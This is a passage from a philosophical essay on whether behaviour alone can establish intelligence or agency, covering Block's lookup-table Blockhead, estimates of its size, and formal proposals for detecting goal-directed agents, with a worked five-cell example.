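The Blockhead doesn't completely match a person. Aunt Bertha could go on talking after an hour, but the machine has nothing stored for longer conversations. At best, its policy matches hers for conversations that fit into an hour. Block admits that he hasn't shown that the machine could duplicate a real person's responses, but says that what he has shown is "close enough for me".

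The matching question requires two systems with the same domain, so the table is better compared with a thinking system that also lasts an hour. One example is a program that works out Aunt Bertha's answers as the conversation goes along and then shuts down for good. If the table stores exactly the answers that this program would give, the two are in total match. Someone with an hour to live is no less intelligent for it, so if a longer-running version of the program would be intelligent, this one should be too. The question is then whether the table is also intelligent.

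Block attributes the table's intelligence to its programmers, and he rejects the objection that the same could be said of any computer. If programmers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he argues, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents who brought it up. But when the table makes a clever pun, it is because a programmer thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compares the table to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, a method he read about in a comic book.

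Borrowed intelligence can't be the whole explanation, though, because Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. For Block, the basic fault is that its processing is so elementary. He thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't say much more about it. He doesn't need a fuller account to reject a behavioural criterion of intelligence. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. But an opponent of behavioural criteria will eventually have to say which mechanisms are rich enough.

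### How large the table would be

A table for a system with memory needs an entry for every history of inputs. If |P| different inputs are possible at each step and the system runs for T steps, the number of entries is

|P| + |P|² + |P|³ + … + |P|ᵀ.

For the line of five cells, a table covering two steps needs 5 + 25 = 30 entries, and one covering ten steps needs 12,207,030. The system on that line needs only five entries because its action depends only on its current cell. A table for conversation can't be shortened this way, because a sensible reply often depends on what someone said much earlier.

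Even a task that requires no memory of earlier inputs can need a huge table. There are 10¹⁰ numbers of up to ten digits, so a table for adding any two of them has 10²⁰ entries. At about 35 bits per answer, it would fill more than 400 million terabytes. A child can do the same sums with a hundred memorised facts about single digits and a rule for carrying.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) considers a table with one response for each possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The table would need 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block mentions a rough figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour's conversation, based on a hundred sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each. A tree would be smaller, because only the judge's sentences branch. If the judge contributes half of the hundred sentences and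 says only meaningful things, the tree has 10⁷⁵⁰ complete paths, which is still too many to store.

The most detailed estimate comes from McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). The judge can type up to 500 characters at a time, which allows about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ different inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ if most of the input must consist of common words. McDermott estimates that the whole tree, with about fifty exchanges, has 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes, but fifty exchanges with 10³⁶⁷ possibilities each would give 10¹⁸³⁵⁰.

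McDermott also notices that each entry in the table must store when to print every character of a reply, as well as the text. Someone who is asked for 347 + 702 and then told to divide 40,803 by 203 ought to take longer over the second problem, and the table needs the stored times to reproduce that difference.

Block is not much troubled by these numbers, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every possible case. He later said that if intelligence were nothing but the ability to pass the Turing test, unintelligent machines that pass should be as impossible as married bachelors, even in a universe with very different laws of physics. The same standard applies to the matching question, which is whether a matching system *must* be an agent.

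In 1981 Block also speculated that the machine might be physically possible. If some matter is infinitely divisible, a tape the size of a human head could store any amount of information. Otherwise, programmers might combine a smaller tree with tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott objects that nobody has found tricks that would substantially reduce a number like 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ without also solving the hard problems of AI. That seems right, and a machine full of such solutions would no longer be a clear example of something unintelligent. Block's later chapter claims only that the table is logically possible, which is enough for the argument.

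### What a short conversation can rule out

Physical limits matter much more to someone trying to find out what an unknown machine is by talking to it. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, grants that Block is right in principle, then calculates how long a test would have to be to rule out every lookup table that could exist in this universe.

Each additional bit of conversation doubles the number of cases a table must cover, so a store of B bits can handle conversations of only about log₂ B bits. Shieber takes an estimate of 10¹²⁰ bits for the information capacity of the universe and generously raises it to 10²⁰⁰. Even a table that large could handle conversations of only about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

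Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, refines the calculation. With one bit in every Planck volume, a region far smaller than an atom, a store as large as the universe could support a test of about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds. Because signals can't travel faster than light, much of the store would be too far away to be useful, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more reasonable density of one terabit per cubic centimetre could support a test of less than six seconds.

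A machine might still pass one test by luck. Shieber deals with this by repeating the test on randomly chosen sequences of remarks. If a machine could handle no more than half of all possible sequences, the chance of it responding sensibly to 750 out of a thousand would be less than 1 in 10²⁷. Success in repeated tests is therefore excellent evidence that the machine has a general capacity and, given the limits on storage, that this capacity doesn't rest on memorised conversations.

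This answers a practical worry about the Turing test but doesn't address the logical point, as Shieber acknowledges. He revises the definition of intelligence to require that a system reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had already considered a similar proposal that Dennett had pressed on him, and called it a capitulation to psychologism because it puts a condition on the system's internal processing. On Shieber's view, behaviour is very strong evidence for the right kind of mechanism, but it doesn't follow that intelligence consists only in behaviour.

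### Does the table give itself away?

Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) disputes the logical point. Ben-Yami agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than the nature of its processing. If this is right, Block's example supports a version of behaviourism. On this view, which echoes a remark Ben-Yami takes from Wittgenstein, the processes inside a speaker could be chaotic without this mattering to psychology.

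The reply works only if the table behaves differently from an intelligent speaker. The difference could show at the end of the hour, when the stored answers run out, or in a second conversation. McDermott points out that a table can pass only if the length of the test is fixed in advance and the judges can't compare notes. If two judges typed the same things to the tree machine, they would get the same replies, with the same pauses.

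Neither difference distinguishes the table from the program that thinks for an hour and shuts down. That program also produces no output after the hour. If it is restored to its starting state, it too will repeat itself, unless it uses fresh random numbers. As McDermott notes, any physical system would do the same if we could reset it completely. Ben-Yami's reply therefore has some force when we compare the Blockhead with a normal person, but it doesn't seem to work when we compare the table with this program. The two have the same policy, so no difference in behaviour can explain why only one of them is intelligent.

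A defender of a purely behavioural definition might remove the test's time limit, since the table would eventually run out of answers. Block replies that people would fail too, because no human could live through a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. A table could store enough to last as long as the median person. The defender could object that people, unlike the table, could in principle go on for ever if they had unlimited memory, never got bored and didn't die. Block concedes that this may be true. But to say what people could do under those conditions, we have to distinguish their language processing from their memory and motivation, and imagine improving some of these parts while leaving the others alone. That is a claim about inner mechanisms, so the defender can't use it.

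### Could the table be thinking?

McDermott questions the other half of the argument, the confidence that the table is unintelligent. He thinks people judge it no more intelligent than a toaster because they compare the wrong things. They picture a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them. But as in the systems reply to Searle, the clerk corresponds to only a small part of the machine, and the rest is a vast table.

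He first observes that a tree of conversations doesn't determine what sort of machine follows it. A machine needs only a few kilobytes to record which of the 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes a conversation has reached. The tree specifies which node comes next, but a machine could get there by reasoning about what Aunt Bertha would say. Any computer that runs for a limited time has a tree like this. He is right, since a policy doesn't determine the mechanism that carries it out, but this gives no reason to count a machine that really does look everything up as an agent.

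For that case, McDermott starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and assumes, for the sake of argument, that the program has whatever mental states a computer can have. It reads a remark, works out a response using its store of beliefs, updates the beliefs and waits for the next remark. He then rewrites the program in steps that never change its behaviour:

1. Right after the program reads a remark, add a separate branch for each remark it could have been.
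2. Within each branch the remark is now known, so work out the response in advance and replace the reasoning with an instruction to print it.
3. Do the same for the second remark within every branch, then for the third, until the hour is used up.

Programmers use small versions of these steps to make software faster. The final product is a huge list of instructions of the form "if the judge has said this and then this, print that", which is equivalent to Block's table. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent. He finds no plausible answer and concludes that we can't rule out that the table has the mental states of the original program.

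This reply casts more doubt on the intuition behind Block's argument than the other replies do, but it has two weaknesses. One is that a series of small steps can lead from one thing to something quite different, as when quicksort with a larger and larger sample gradually stops being a quick method of sorting. The other is that the second step moves the computation to an earlier time. To find out how the model of Aunt Bertha would reply to a remark, the rewriting process apparently has to run the model on that remark, or do something very like it. By McDermott's own assumption, the thinking may then take place while the table is being made. He rules out tables made by actors who play through every conversation, because such a table would only pass on the actors' thoughts. It isn't clear why running the model through every conversation should be different.

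At the start, the program has a stored record that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb, and it consults this record whenever the question comes up. At the end, the record is gone, and the answer "Herb" appears in a huge number of branches. Someone who studied the whole table could still work out what she believes about her husband, but the mechanism no longer uses that information as a belief.

### Outputs per bit

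If the trouble with tables is that they store too much, we might try measuring it. Choi proposes a quantity called intelligence density:

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S).

N(S) is the number of independent outputs that a system S can give to different inputs, and C(S) is the length of a complete description of S, including its program and stored data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't shorten the description of the other. For a table with m entries of b bits each, the density is log₂ m / (mb), which falls towards zero as the table grows. The table of 100-word conversations has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

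A multiplication table for all pairs of numbers from 1 to 100 has 10,000 entries. At Choi's figure of seven bits each, the table takes 70,000 bits, so its density is about 13.3/70,000, or 0.0002. The multiplication method taught at school needs the ten-by-ten table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits in total. Its density for numbers of n digits is roughly 6.6n/800, which is 0.017 for two digits and 0.83 for a hundred. The description stays the same length however long the numbers are, so the density grows without limit. Choi says that such a system *knows* its domain, while a system whose description grows in step with the number of its outputs only memorises.

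This measure is not behavioural, because the length of the description depends on the mechanism, while the number of outputs depends only on the policy. Choi intends this, and notes that the measure separates a table from an algorithm even when their outputs match. A programmer could also lower a program's density without changing any output, by adding a million bits of text that the program never reads. We could make the measure behavioural by replacing C with the length of the *shortest* program that has the same policy. But then the table and the algorithm would get the same score, and the measure would no longer exclude the Blockhead.

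Choi suggests that an interrogator can expose a lookup table by asking one question beyond its stored range. This works if the other system can answer that question, but not if both systems have the same bounded domain, which is the case that matters here.

Description length is also a crude guide to how a system works inside. Block imagines a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It stores no conversations, and it can simulate you for a decade with the same equations it uses for an hour, so it would avoid the table's low density. Block thinks it isn't intelligent either, although he admits his case is incomplete. The measure also doesn't address agency. Choi says it requires no goals, and the school method of multiplication gets the highest score although it has none.

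### From conversation to action

The Blockhead only talks, but Block extends the idea to a robot. He argues that an intelligent being could have senses with limited resolution. A Martian's eyes, for example, might deliver pictures made of black and white dots. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, possible pictures of 100 by 100 dots. At one picture per second, a minute of vision allows more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ different sequences. That number is finite, so in principle a table could store a movement for each sequence.

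Suppose that a robot with such a table crosses a room and fetches a glass of water. It walks round a chair that someone pushes into its path, and if the first glass is empty it tries another. It behaves as it rationally would if it wanted water and had some true beliefs, so it is an as-if agent. It is harder to say whether it does these things *in order to* get the water.

Block's verdict about intelligence doesn't settle whether a lookup table can be an agent. People who use a thin notion of agency often call a thermostat a very simple agent, though it is no more intelligent than a toaster. The five-row policy for the line of cells is also a lookup table if a system stores it in that form, and that system looked like a simple agent earlier. It would be odd if adding rows to a table removed its agency. The Blockhead probably seems like a fraud partly because its mechanism is so poor compared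 with its rich behaviour, and a small table lacks that contrast because its behaviour is simple too.

A planner can have the same policy as the table. It stores the goal, cell 3, and a model in which "right" adds one to the cell number and "left" subtracts one. In each cell, it tries the three actions in the model and picks the one that ends nearest the goal. If an engineer changes the stored goal to cell 4, the planner's actions in cells 3 and 4 both change. To make the same change in the table, she has to rewrite both entries. If she changes the entry for cell 3 to "right" but forgets the one for cell 4, the system will move back and forth between the two cells forever.

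When we say the planner goes left because that leads towards cell 3, we describe part of how it produces the action. The table would return "left" for cell 5 wherever that led. Somebody may have written the entry because of where going left leads, but the table doesn't use that outcome when it retrieves the entry.

One could object that people also act from habit. An experienced driver brakes at a red light without considering the consequences, and we still say that she brakes in order to stop, partly because she would change the habit if it stopped serving her purposes. But a table that matches her on every history of inputs also contains the changed behaviour, such as using the handbrake if the brakes fail. So we can't use adaptability that shows up in response to inputs to distinguish the driver from the table.

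The remaining difference between the planner and the table appears only when someone changes their internals. The planner seems to act for its goal in a sense that the table doesn't, because the goal is one of the causes of what the planner does. Whether we need that sense depends on our purpose. A person who wants to keep the robot away from the water can treat both versions alike. An engineer who wants it to fetch the newspaper instead could change one stored goal in the planner, but she would have to check more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries in the table.

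## Can a definition based on behaviour alone pick out agents?

A behavioural criterion has to treat the planner and the lookup table alike, but we learn nothing from it if stones, jammed switches and broken thermostats also pass. The natural definition of an agent as a system whose behaviour serves some goal excludes nothing, because every policy serves at least the goal of doing exactly what the system does. This is the *triviality problem*, and any formal definition of this kind has to avoid it.

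Researchers haven't settled on a solution. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work in the field, treats "goal" and "belief" as terms that still need precise definitions. Meanwhile, researchers can measure an AI system's *time horizon*, the difficulty of the hardest tasks it completes about half the time. This tracks agency through success at tasks, without specifying what a goal is.

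### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues ask whether describing a system by its goal explains its behaviour better than describing the behaviour directly. A *device* description is a function from the system's history to its next output. An *agent* description specifies a utility or reward function that the system is trying to maximise, and we have to work out which actions would maximise it.

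They illustrate the difference with three examples from Dennett. Physics describes a falling stone better than a "want" to reach the ground does, because the want doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network plays well even without searching ahead. A direct description of the network would be a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So on this approach, a system that merely reacts can be a clear case of an agent.

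The comparison uses Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change probabilities. The observer starts by giving "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. Let *a* be the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged by their weights, give to the observed outputs, and let *d* be the same for the device descriptions. Then

P(agent, given the record) = a / (a + d).

For the line of five cells, suppose the device descriptions are the 3⁵ = 243 possible tables, all equally likely, and the agent descriptions are the five goals of reaching a particular cell and staying there. An observer tries the system once in each cell. Only one table gives the five observed outputs, so d = 1/243. Only the goal of cell 3 gives them, so a = 1/5. The odds that the system is an agent are 243 to 5, or about 49 to 1. They favour an agent because there are few goals and most tables don't match any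 of them, so a match is unlikely to be an accident.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move, which allows about 280 trillion different tables. Their agents each seek one balloon, usually by the best route but with some mistakes. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves. The log probabilities they report correspond to these odds:

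| Path | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Forward, turning at each wall | device | over 20 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

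Most of these verdicts probably match what people would say. The clumsy route to the blue balloon gets longer odds than the direct route to the magenta one, partly because a longer route provides more evidence.

The odds for the path that changes direction come from a version of the method in which agents may switch goals. If every agent has to keep one goal throughout, the path looks very inefficient, and the reported figures favour a device by about a trillion to one. The same record can therefore yield overwhelming odds for an agent or for a device, depending on which agents the observer includes. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

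### A goal for every policy

A longer record would not remove the dependence on the observer. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) suppose a theorist knows a system's whole policy, and ask which goals and beliefs the theorist could consistently attribute to it. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

They represent the policy as a *transducer*, which at each step gives a probability for every possible output. After it produces an output and receives an input, it becomes a new transducer, whose probabilities may depend on both.

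A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that receives the system's outputs and sends it inputs. At each step it also emits a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system never sees. A policy is *optimal* for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving success at least once. If the system's policy is optimal, the theorist may describe the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting that success. This description doesn't depend on the system's real surroundings, so the attributed beliefs may be wildly false.

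These attributed beliefs do change over time much as beliefs should. McGregor and colleagues show that an optimal system can always be described as updating them by Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet. The assumption is needed because a second success is worth nothing to the system. Suppose its first step either succeeds and leads to situation X, or fails and leads to situation Y, and the system can't tell which has happened. Action A would bring a second success in X, but only action B would bring a first success in Y. The system should choose B even if X has a probability of 90 per cent.

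However, every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment. In the "doom environment", success never happens, so all policies do equally well and are therefore optimal. We could exclude this case by requiring a policy to be *uniquely* optimal, so that every other policy does worse. But the policies that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, which always give the same output after the same history.

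Half of the proof shows that no random policy can be uniquely optimal. A random policy is a mixture of other policies. For example, flipping a coin to choose between "left" and "right" mixes a policy of going left with a policy of going right. The random policy's chance of success is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well as the mixture.

For the other half, McGregor and colleagues take any deterministic policy and construct a teleo-environment for it. This environment sends random inputs and gives the system a three-quarters chance of success at every step. If the system departs from the policy, the environment permanently becomes the doom environment. A system that follows the policy keeps getting chances, so it succeeds with probability 1, whereas any other system might depart from the policy before its first success and then never succeed. The environment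 must be able to send every possible input, because otherwise a system could depart from the policy only on inputs it never receives and still succeed with probability 1.

A jammed machine could output 0 or 1 but always outputs 0, whatever input it receives. In its testing environment, a machine that outputs 0 twice and then 1 gets three chances, each of which fails with probability 1/4, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/4)³ = 63/64. The jammed machine succeeds with probability 1, so its policy is uniquely optimal in that environment, and a theorist may describe it as believing that a single 1 would ruin everything. The same argument applies to the broken thermostat.

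Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors at random has a good reason to be unpredictable, but random play isn't uniquely optimal for any teleo-environment. A test of agency based on unique optimality would therefore exclude this player, even though it would count jammed machines as agents.

McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It shows that if agents are systems that are optimal for some goal and set of beliefs, their behaviour has no special feature that would identify them, except that uniquely optimal behaviour is never random. They present this as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues, which assumes that we already have suitable classes of agents and devices.

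The challenge is real, but it doesn't refute the comparison of descriptions. The testing environment has to detect every departure from the policy, so specifying the environment requires specifying the whole policy. A description that attributes the goal is therefore no shorter than a direct one. Dennett gives essentially the same answer about the lectern. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real system's behaviour by such a belief will rarely if ever be fruitful, but they concede that their framework can't express this. It determines which attributions are consistent with a policy, but not which are better, more natural or more useful.

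### Four choices

Excluding the trivial goals requires something besides the policy. For Abel and colleagues, how to exclude them is one of four choices an observer has to make, one for each of their conditions for agency. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

Besides the learning program with its random number generator, the paper illustrates an agent's boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person holds a stick, the stick may count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

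An agent is supposed to be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings by itself, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it seems to be moved by its environment. To make this distinction precise, the observer draws up a causal model, and the choice of variables can determine whether the model contains an agent.

The observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. For example, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because no action could do better.

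Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour the observer decides to count. For example, a policy that gives one fixed action for each input adapts if any change in output counts, since different inputs can produce different actions. But it doesn't adapt if the only changes that count are changes in its response to the same input.

Abel and colleagues argue for these claims philosophically, without a formal proof, and leave an exact definition of reference frames to later work. Their step from the conditions to agency also has a gap. Even if the verdict on each condition can vary with the frame, some systems might pass all four, or fail at least one, in every reasonable frame. A person seems a good candidate for the first group and a stone for the second.

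Abel and colleagues also call the choices of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that several choices are possible. A car's speed depends on a frame too, since a passenger and a pedestrian measure it differently. But its speed is objective once we pick a frame, and physics has a rule for converting between frames. Nobody has supplied such a rule for agency. Abel and colleagues do suggest that observers might choose frames by their power to predict or explain.

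Even a strict behaviourist has to choose a boundary between the system and its environment. Requiring the system to be the source of its actions isn't a purely behavioural condition if it depends on a causal model of what happens inside the system. A definition must also specify which goals are meaningful.

### Shorter descriptions

One principle is to prefer simple explanations. "It seeks cell 3" is simpler than a list of five reactions, while a goal of doing exactly what the list says is no simpler than the list. Preferring simplicity therefore seems to exclude exactly the goals we want it to.

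Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how to infer what people want from what they do. They assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy. To allow for human error, they split the explanation of a policy into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's reasoning and biases.

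For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward. The proof is one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy. The policy on the line of five cells therefore fits any reward whatever. Here are four of its possible explanations:

- The system wants to be in cell 3 and plans well.
- It wants to be anywhere except cell 3 and always picks the worst plan for that aim.
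- It wants nothing and has a fixed reaction to each cell.
- It wants to go right in cells 1 and 2, stay in cell 3 and go left in cells 4 and 5, and it takes whichever action is most rewarding at that moment.

All four give the same action for every input, so no further observation could decide between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Given the simplest pair that yields some policy, a few more lines of code can apply the planner to the reward to get the policy, then output a planner that always returns that policy, paired with a reward of zero. The explanation that a system wants nothing and just reacts this way is therefore never much longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same policy and also adds very little length, so we can't use simplicity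 to tell wanting something from wanting its opposite.

They expect the sensible explanation of human behaviour to be longer than these degenerate ones, because it would have to record many details about human bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They give several arguments for this but present it as a conjecture.

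Their main concern is which goals a person has, but the explanation in which the person wants nothing is directly relevant to agency, because it is a device description. Orseau and colleagues met the same problem when they considered weighting every possible program by its length. A program that plays Go perfectly by searching every line of play is a short device description. More generally, a device description can consist of a goal and an "interpreter", a program that works out the best actions for any goal. The interpreter has a fixed length, so a device description never needs to be much longer than an agent description.

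The search would take far too long, however, so Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs as well as long ones. This creates the opposite problem, where everything may look like an agent, because the penalty counts every computation a device makes but not the computation needed to find an agent's best actions. As a possible correction, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals. That may give sensible results, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how large the correction should be. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that penalising running time wouldn't solve their own problem, because a program can recognise the degenerate pairs and skip the extra computation.

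For a system that goes right in all five cells, the result depends heavily on the language we use for descriptions. If all 243 tables are equally likely, then *d* = 1/243, as before. The goal of reaching cell 5 also fits. Going right and staying have the same effect in cell 5, so an agent with this goal would choose "right" half the time there, and *a* = 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10. The odds are about 24 to 1 for an agent. But an observer might find it natural to give half of the device weight to the three tables that have the same action in every cell. Then *d* rises to about 0.17, and the odds are 1.7 to 1 for a device.

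If we use one fixed language for every system, the test is still behavioural, but its result depends on both the policy and the language.

### Better predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea of predictive usefulness into a number. They measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it is pursuing a certain goal than by guessing at random.

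Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, they consider every level of competence at getting cheese and pick the one that best predicts the mouse, which here gives a probability of 0.8 that it goes towards the cheese. They score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. This prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and a random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. Goal-directedness is 0.69 for a mouse that always gets the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random.

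This measure does well on some awkward cases. A system always scores zero for a goal that it can't affect, so a stone scores zero for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that goes right every time also scores zero, because it finds the cheese only half the time and the goal doesn't help us predict what it does. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could give such a mouse a negative score instead, but left the sign out for simplicity.

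The definition can still become trivial. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the goal can be about the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals that concern something else, such as where the cheese ends up. But the observer has to choose what to measure, and excluding the system's actions doesn't help much if the observer chooses a direct trace of them. For example, if we measure the mouse's final position instead of whether it gets the cheese, the mouse that always goes right appears to want to be on the right, and its score rises from 0 to 0.69.

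In an experiment with a 4 by 10 grid, researchers made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. Optimal policies then scored lower on goal-directedness towards the official goal, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour. The optimal policies headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted them better. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell a goal from a more detailed version of it. A tennis player, for example, may be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well a formal model fits a system, and can't be considered objective.

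That conclusion seems too strong if it means that the scores are a matter of taste, because anyone who uses the same grid, variables and policy will get 0.19 for the first mouse. But the score depends on the environment as well as the policy, since the same moves may lead to cheese in one grid and away from it in another. It also depends on how often each input occurs. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently at the start and then spend their time in different parts of the environment.

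MacDermott and colleagues describe their measure as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong variables. They say that looking inside a system might reveal which variables its goals concern, although in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

### Doing well with limited means

Real agents have limited memory and time, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that taking these limits into account would provide the missing measure of good attributions. We could ask whether a policy is the best that a system with certain limits could follow, rather than the best of all possible policies.

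They use a version of a classic puzzle about an absent-minded driver. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver needs to take the second one but can't remember passing any. A driver who always turns off will take the first exit, and one who never turns off will miss them all. If the driver turns off with probability *p* at each exit, the chance of taking the second is (1 − *p*)*p*, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at *p* = 1/2. So the uniquely best policy for a driver without memory is random. A driver with memory could pass the first exit and take the second.

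This removes one oddity of the theorem, because a random policy can now be uniquely optimal. It also means the observer must choose which policies to compare. If the comparison is too narrow, everything meets the definition again, even a stone, because it does as well as anything limited to a stone's options.

A test that takes a system's limits from the system itself depends on structure, not only on behaviour. Imagine two driving machines that both leave the road at each exit with probability 1/2. One has no memory, while the other has plenty and never uses it. They have the same policy, but only the first is doing as well as its memory allows. We can work out from the policy the least memory a system needs, but not how much it has.

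A tester could avoid this by estimating a system's limits from its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures a system's capabilities in controlled settings, then compares its behaviour with the best use of those capabilities. This is still a behavioural test, because the controlled settings are just more inputs. It would give both machines the same result, since no trial can detect a memory that never affects any output.

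Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of what we might learn from an agent's internal workings. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so she stays in and they compare hands. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that Bob probably doesn't hold the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read Alice's program would see which motive she had.

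The two programs don't match on every input, though. If Bob played timidly while Alice held the same cards, the first program would still call and the second would fold. The example shows how the inside of a system can explain a single action, but testing more inputs would also distinguish the programs. If two systems matched on every input, only their insides could distinguish them, and reading those requires some interpretation. The human brain has no labels, and even in a program we have to be confident that a variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for that chance.

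## Does an agent's function remain an agent's function when inputs are removed?

For the system on the line of five cells, whether its function remains an agent's function depends on which inputs we remove. The system goes right in cells 1 and 2, stays in cell 3, and goes left in cells 4 and 5. A device that goes right in every cell, regardless of where that leads, gives the same outputs in cells 1 and 2. Restricted to those two cells, the system's policy and the device's are the same function, because they have the same domain and outputs. Under a behavioural criterion, we therefore can't classify that function as an agent's policy when it comes from the system and as a mere device's when it comes from the device.

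However, the policy gives "right" on cell 2 and "left" on cell 4, which still looks like heading for something in between. The policy is constant on seven of the 31 non-empty subsets of the five cells: the five single cells, the pair 1 and 2, and the pair 4 and 5. It gives at least two different actions on the other 24. Any deterministic policy is constant on a single cell, because a function with one input has only one output. This is true even if the input is a chess position and the output is a world champion's move.

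William James noticed a similar effect in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage quoted in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Iron filings fly to a magnet, and Romeo goes just as directly to Juliet if nothing stands in his way. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs over it or finds a way round. Air bubbles rising under an upturned jar of water stay there, while a frog explores until it finds its way down past the rim. With the lover, James writes, "it is the end which is fixed", and the path can change. If we leave out the situations with obstacles, Romeo and the filings do the same thing.

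### All inputs or some inputs

Let G(x) be the set of actions that serve the goal in cell x, meaning those that bring the system nearer to cell 3 or keep it there. G(1) and G(2) contain only "right", G(3) only "stay", and G(4) and G(5) only "left". For a policy π with domain D, here are two conditions that it seems reasonable to require of an agent:

- *Success*: for every x in D, π(x) is in G(x).
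- *Contrast*: there are x and y in D such that π(x) ≠ π(y).

If π satisfies success on D, so does its restriction to any subset S of D. Every x in S is also in D, so π(x) is in G(x), and the restriction gives the same output at x. Contrast is preserved when π is extended to a larger domain by a function that agrees with π wherever π has a value, because x and y are still among the inputs and still get different outputs.

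Neither result holds in the other direction. Restricting the policy to cells 1 and 2 removes contrast. Extending that restriction with "right" in cell 3 removes success, because the system then moves away from its goal.

A function that meets a criterion demanding both success and contrast can therefore stop meeting it when inputs are removed or added. The full policy meets the criterion, but its restriction to cells 1 and 2 doesn't. The restriction to cells 2 and 4 meets it, but if we extend that restriction with "left" in cell 3, the system goes back and forth between cells 2 and 3, so the extended function fails the criterion.

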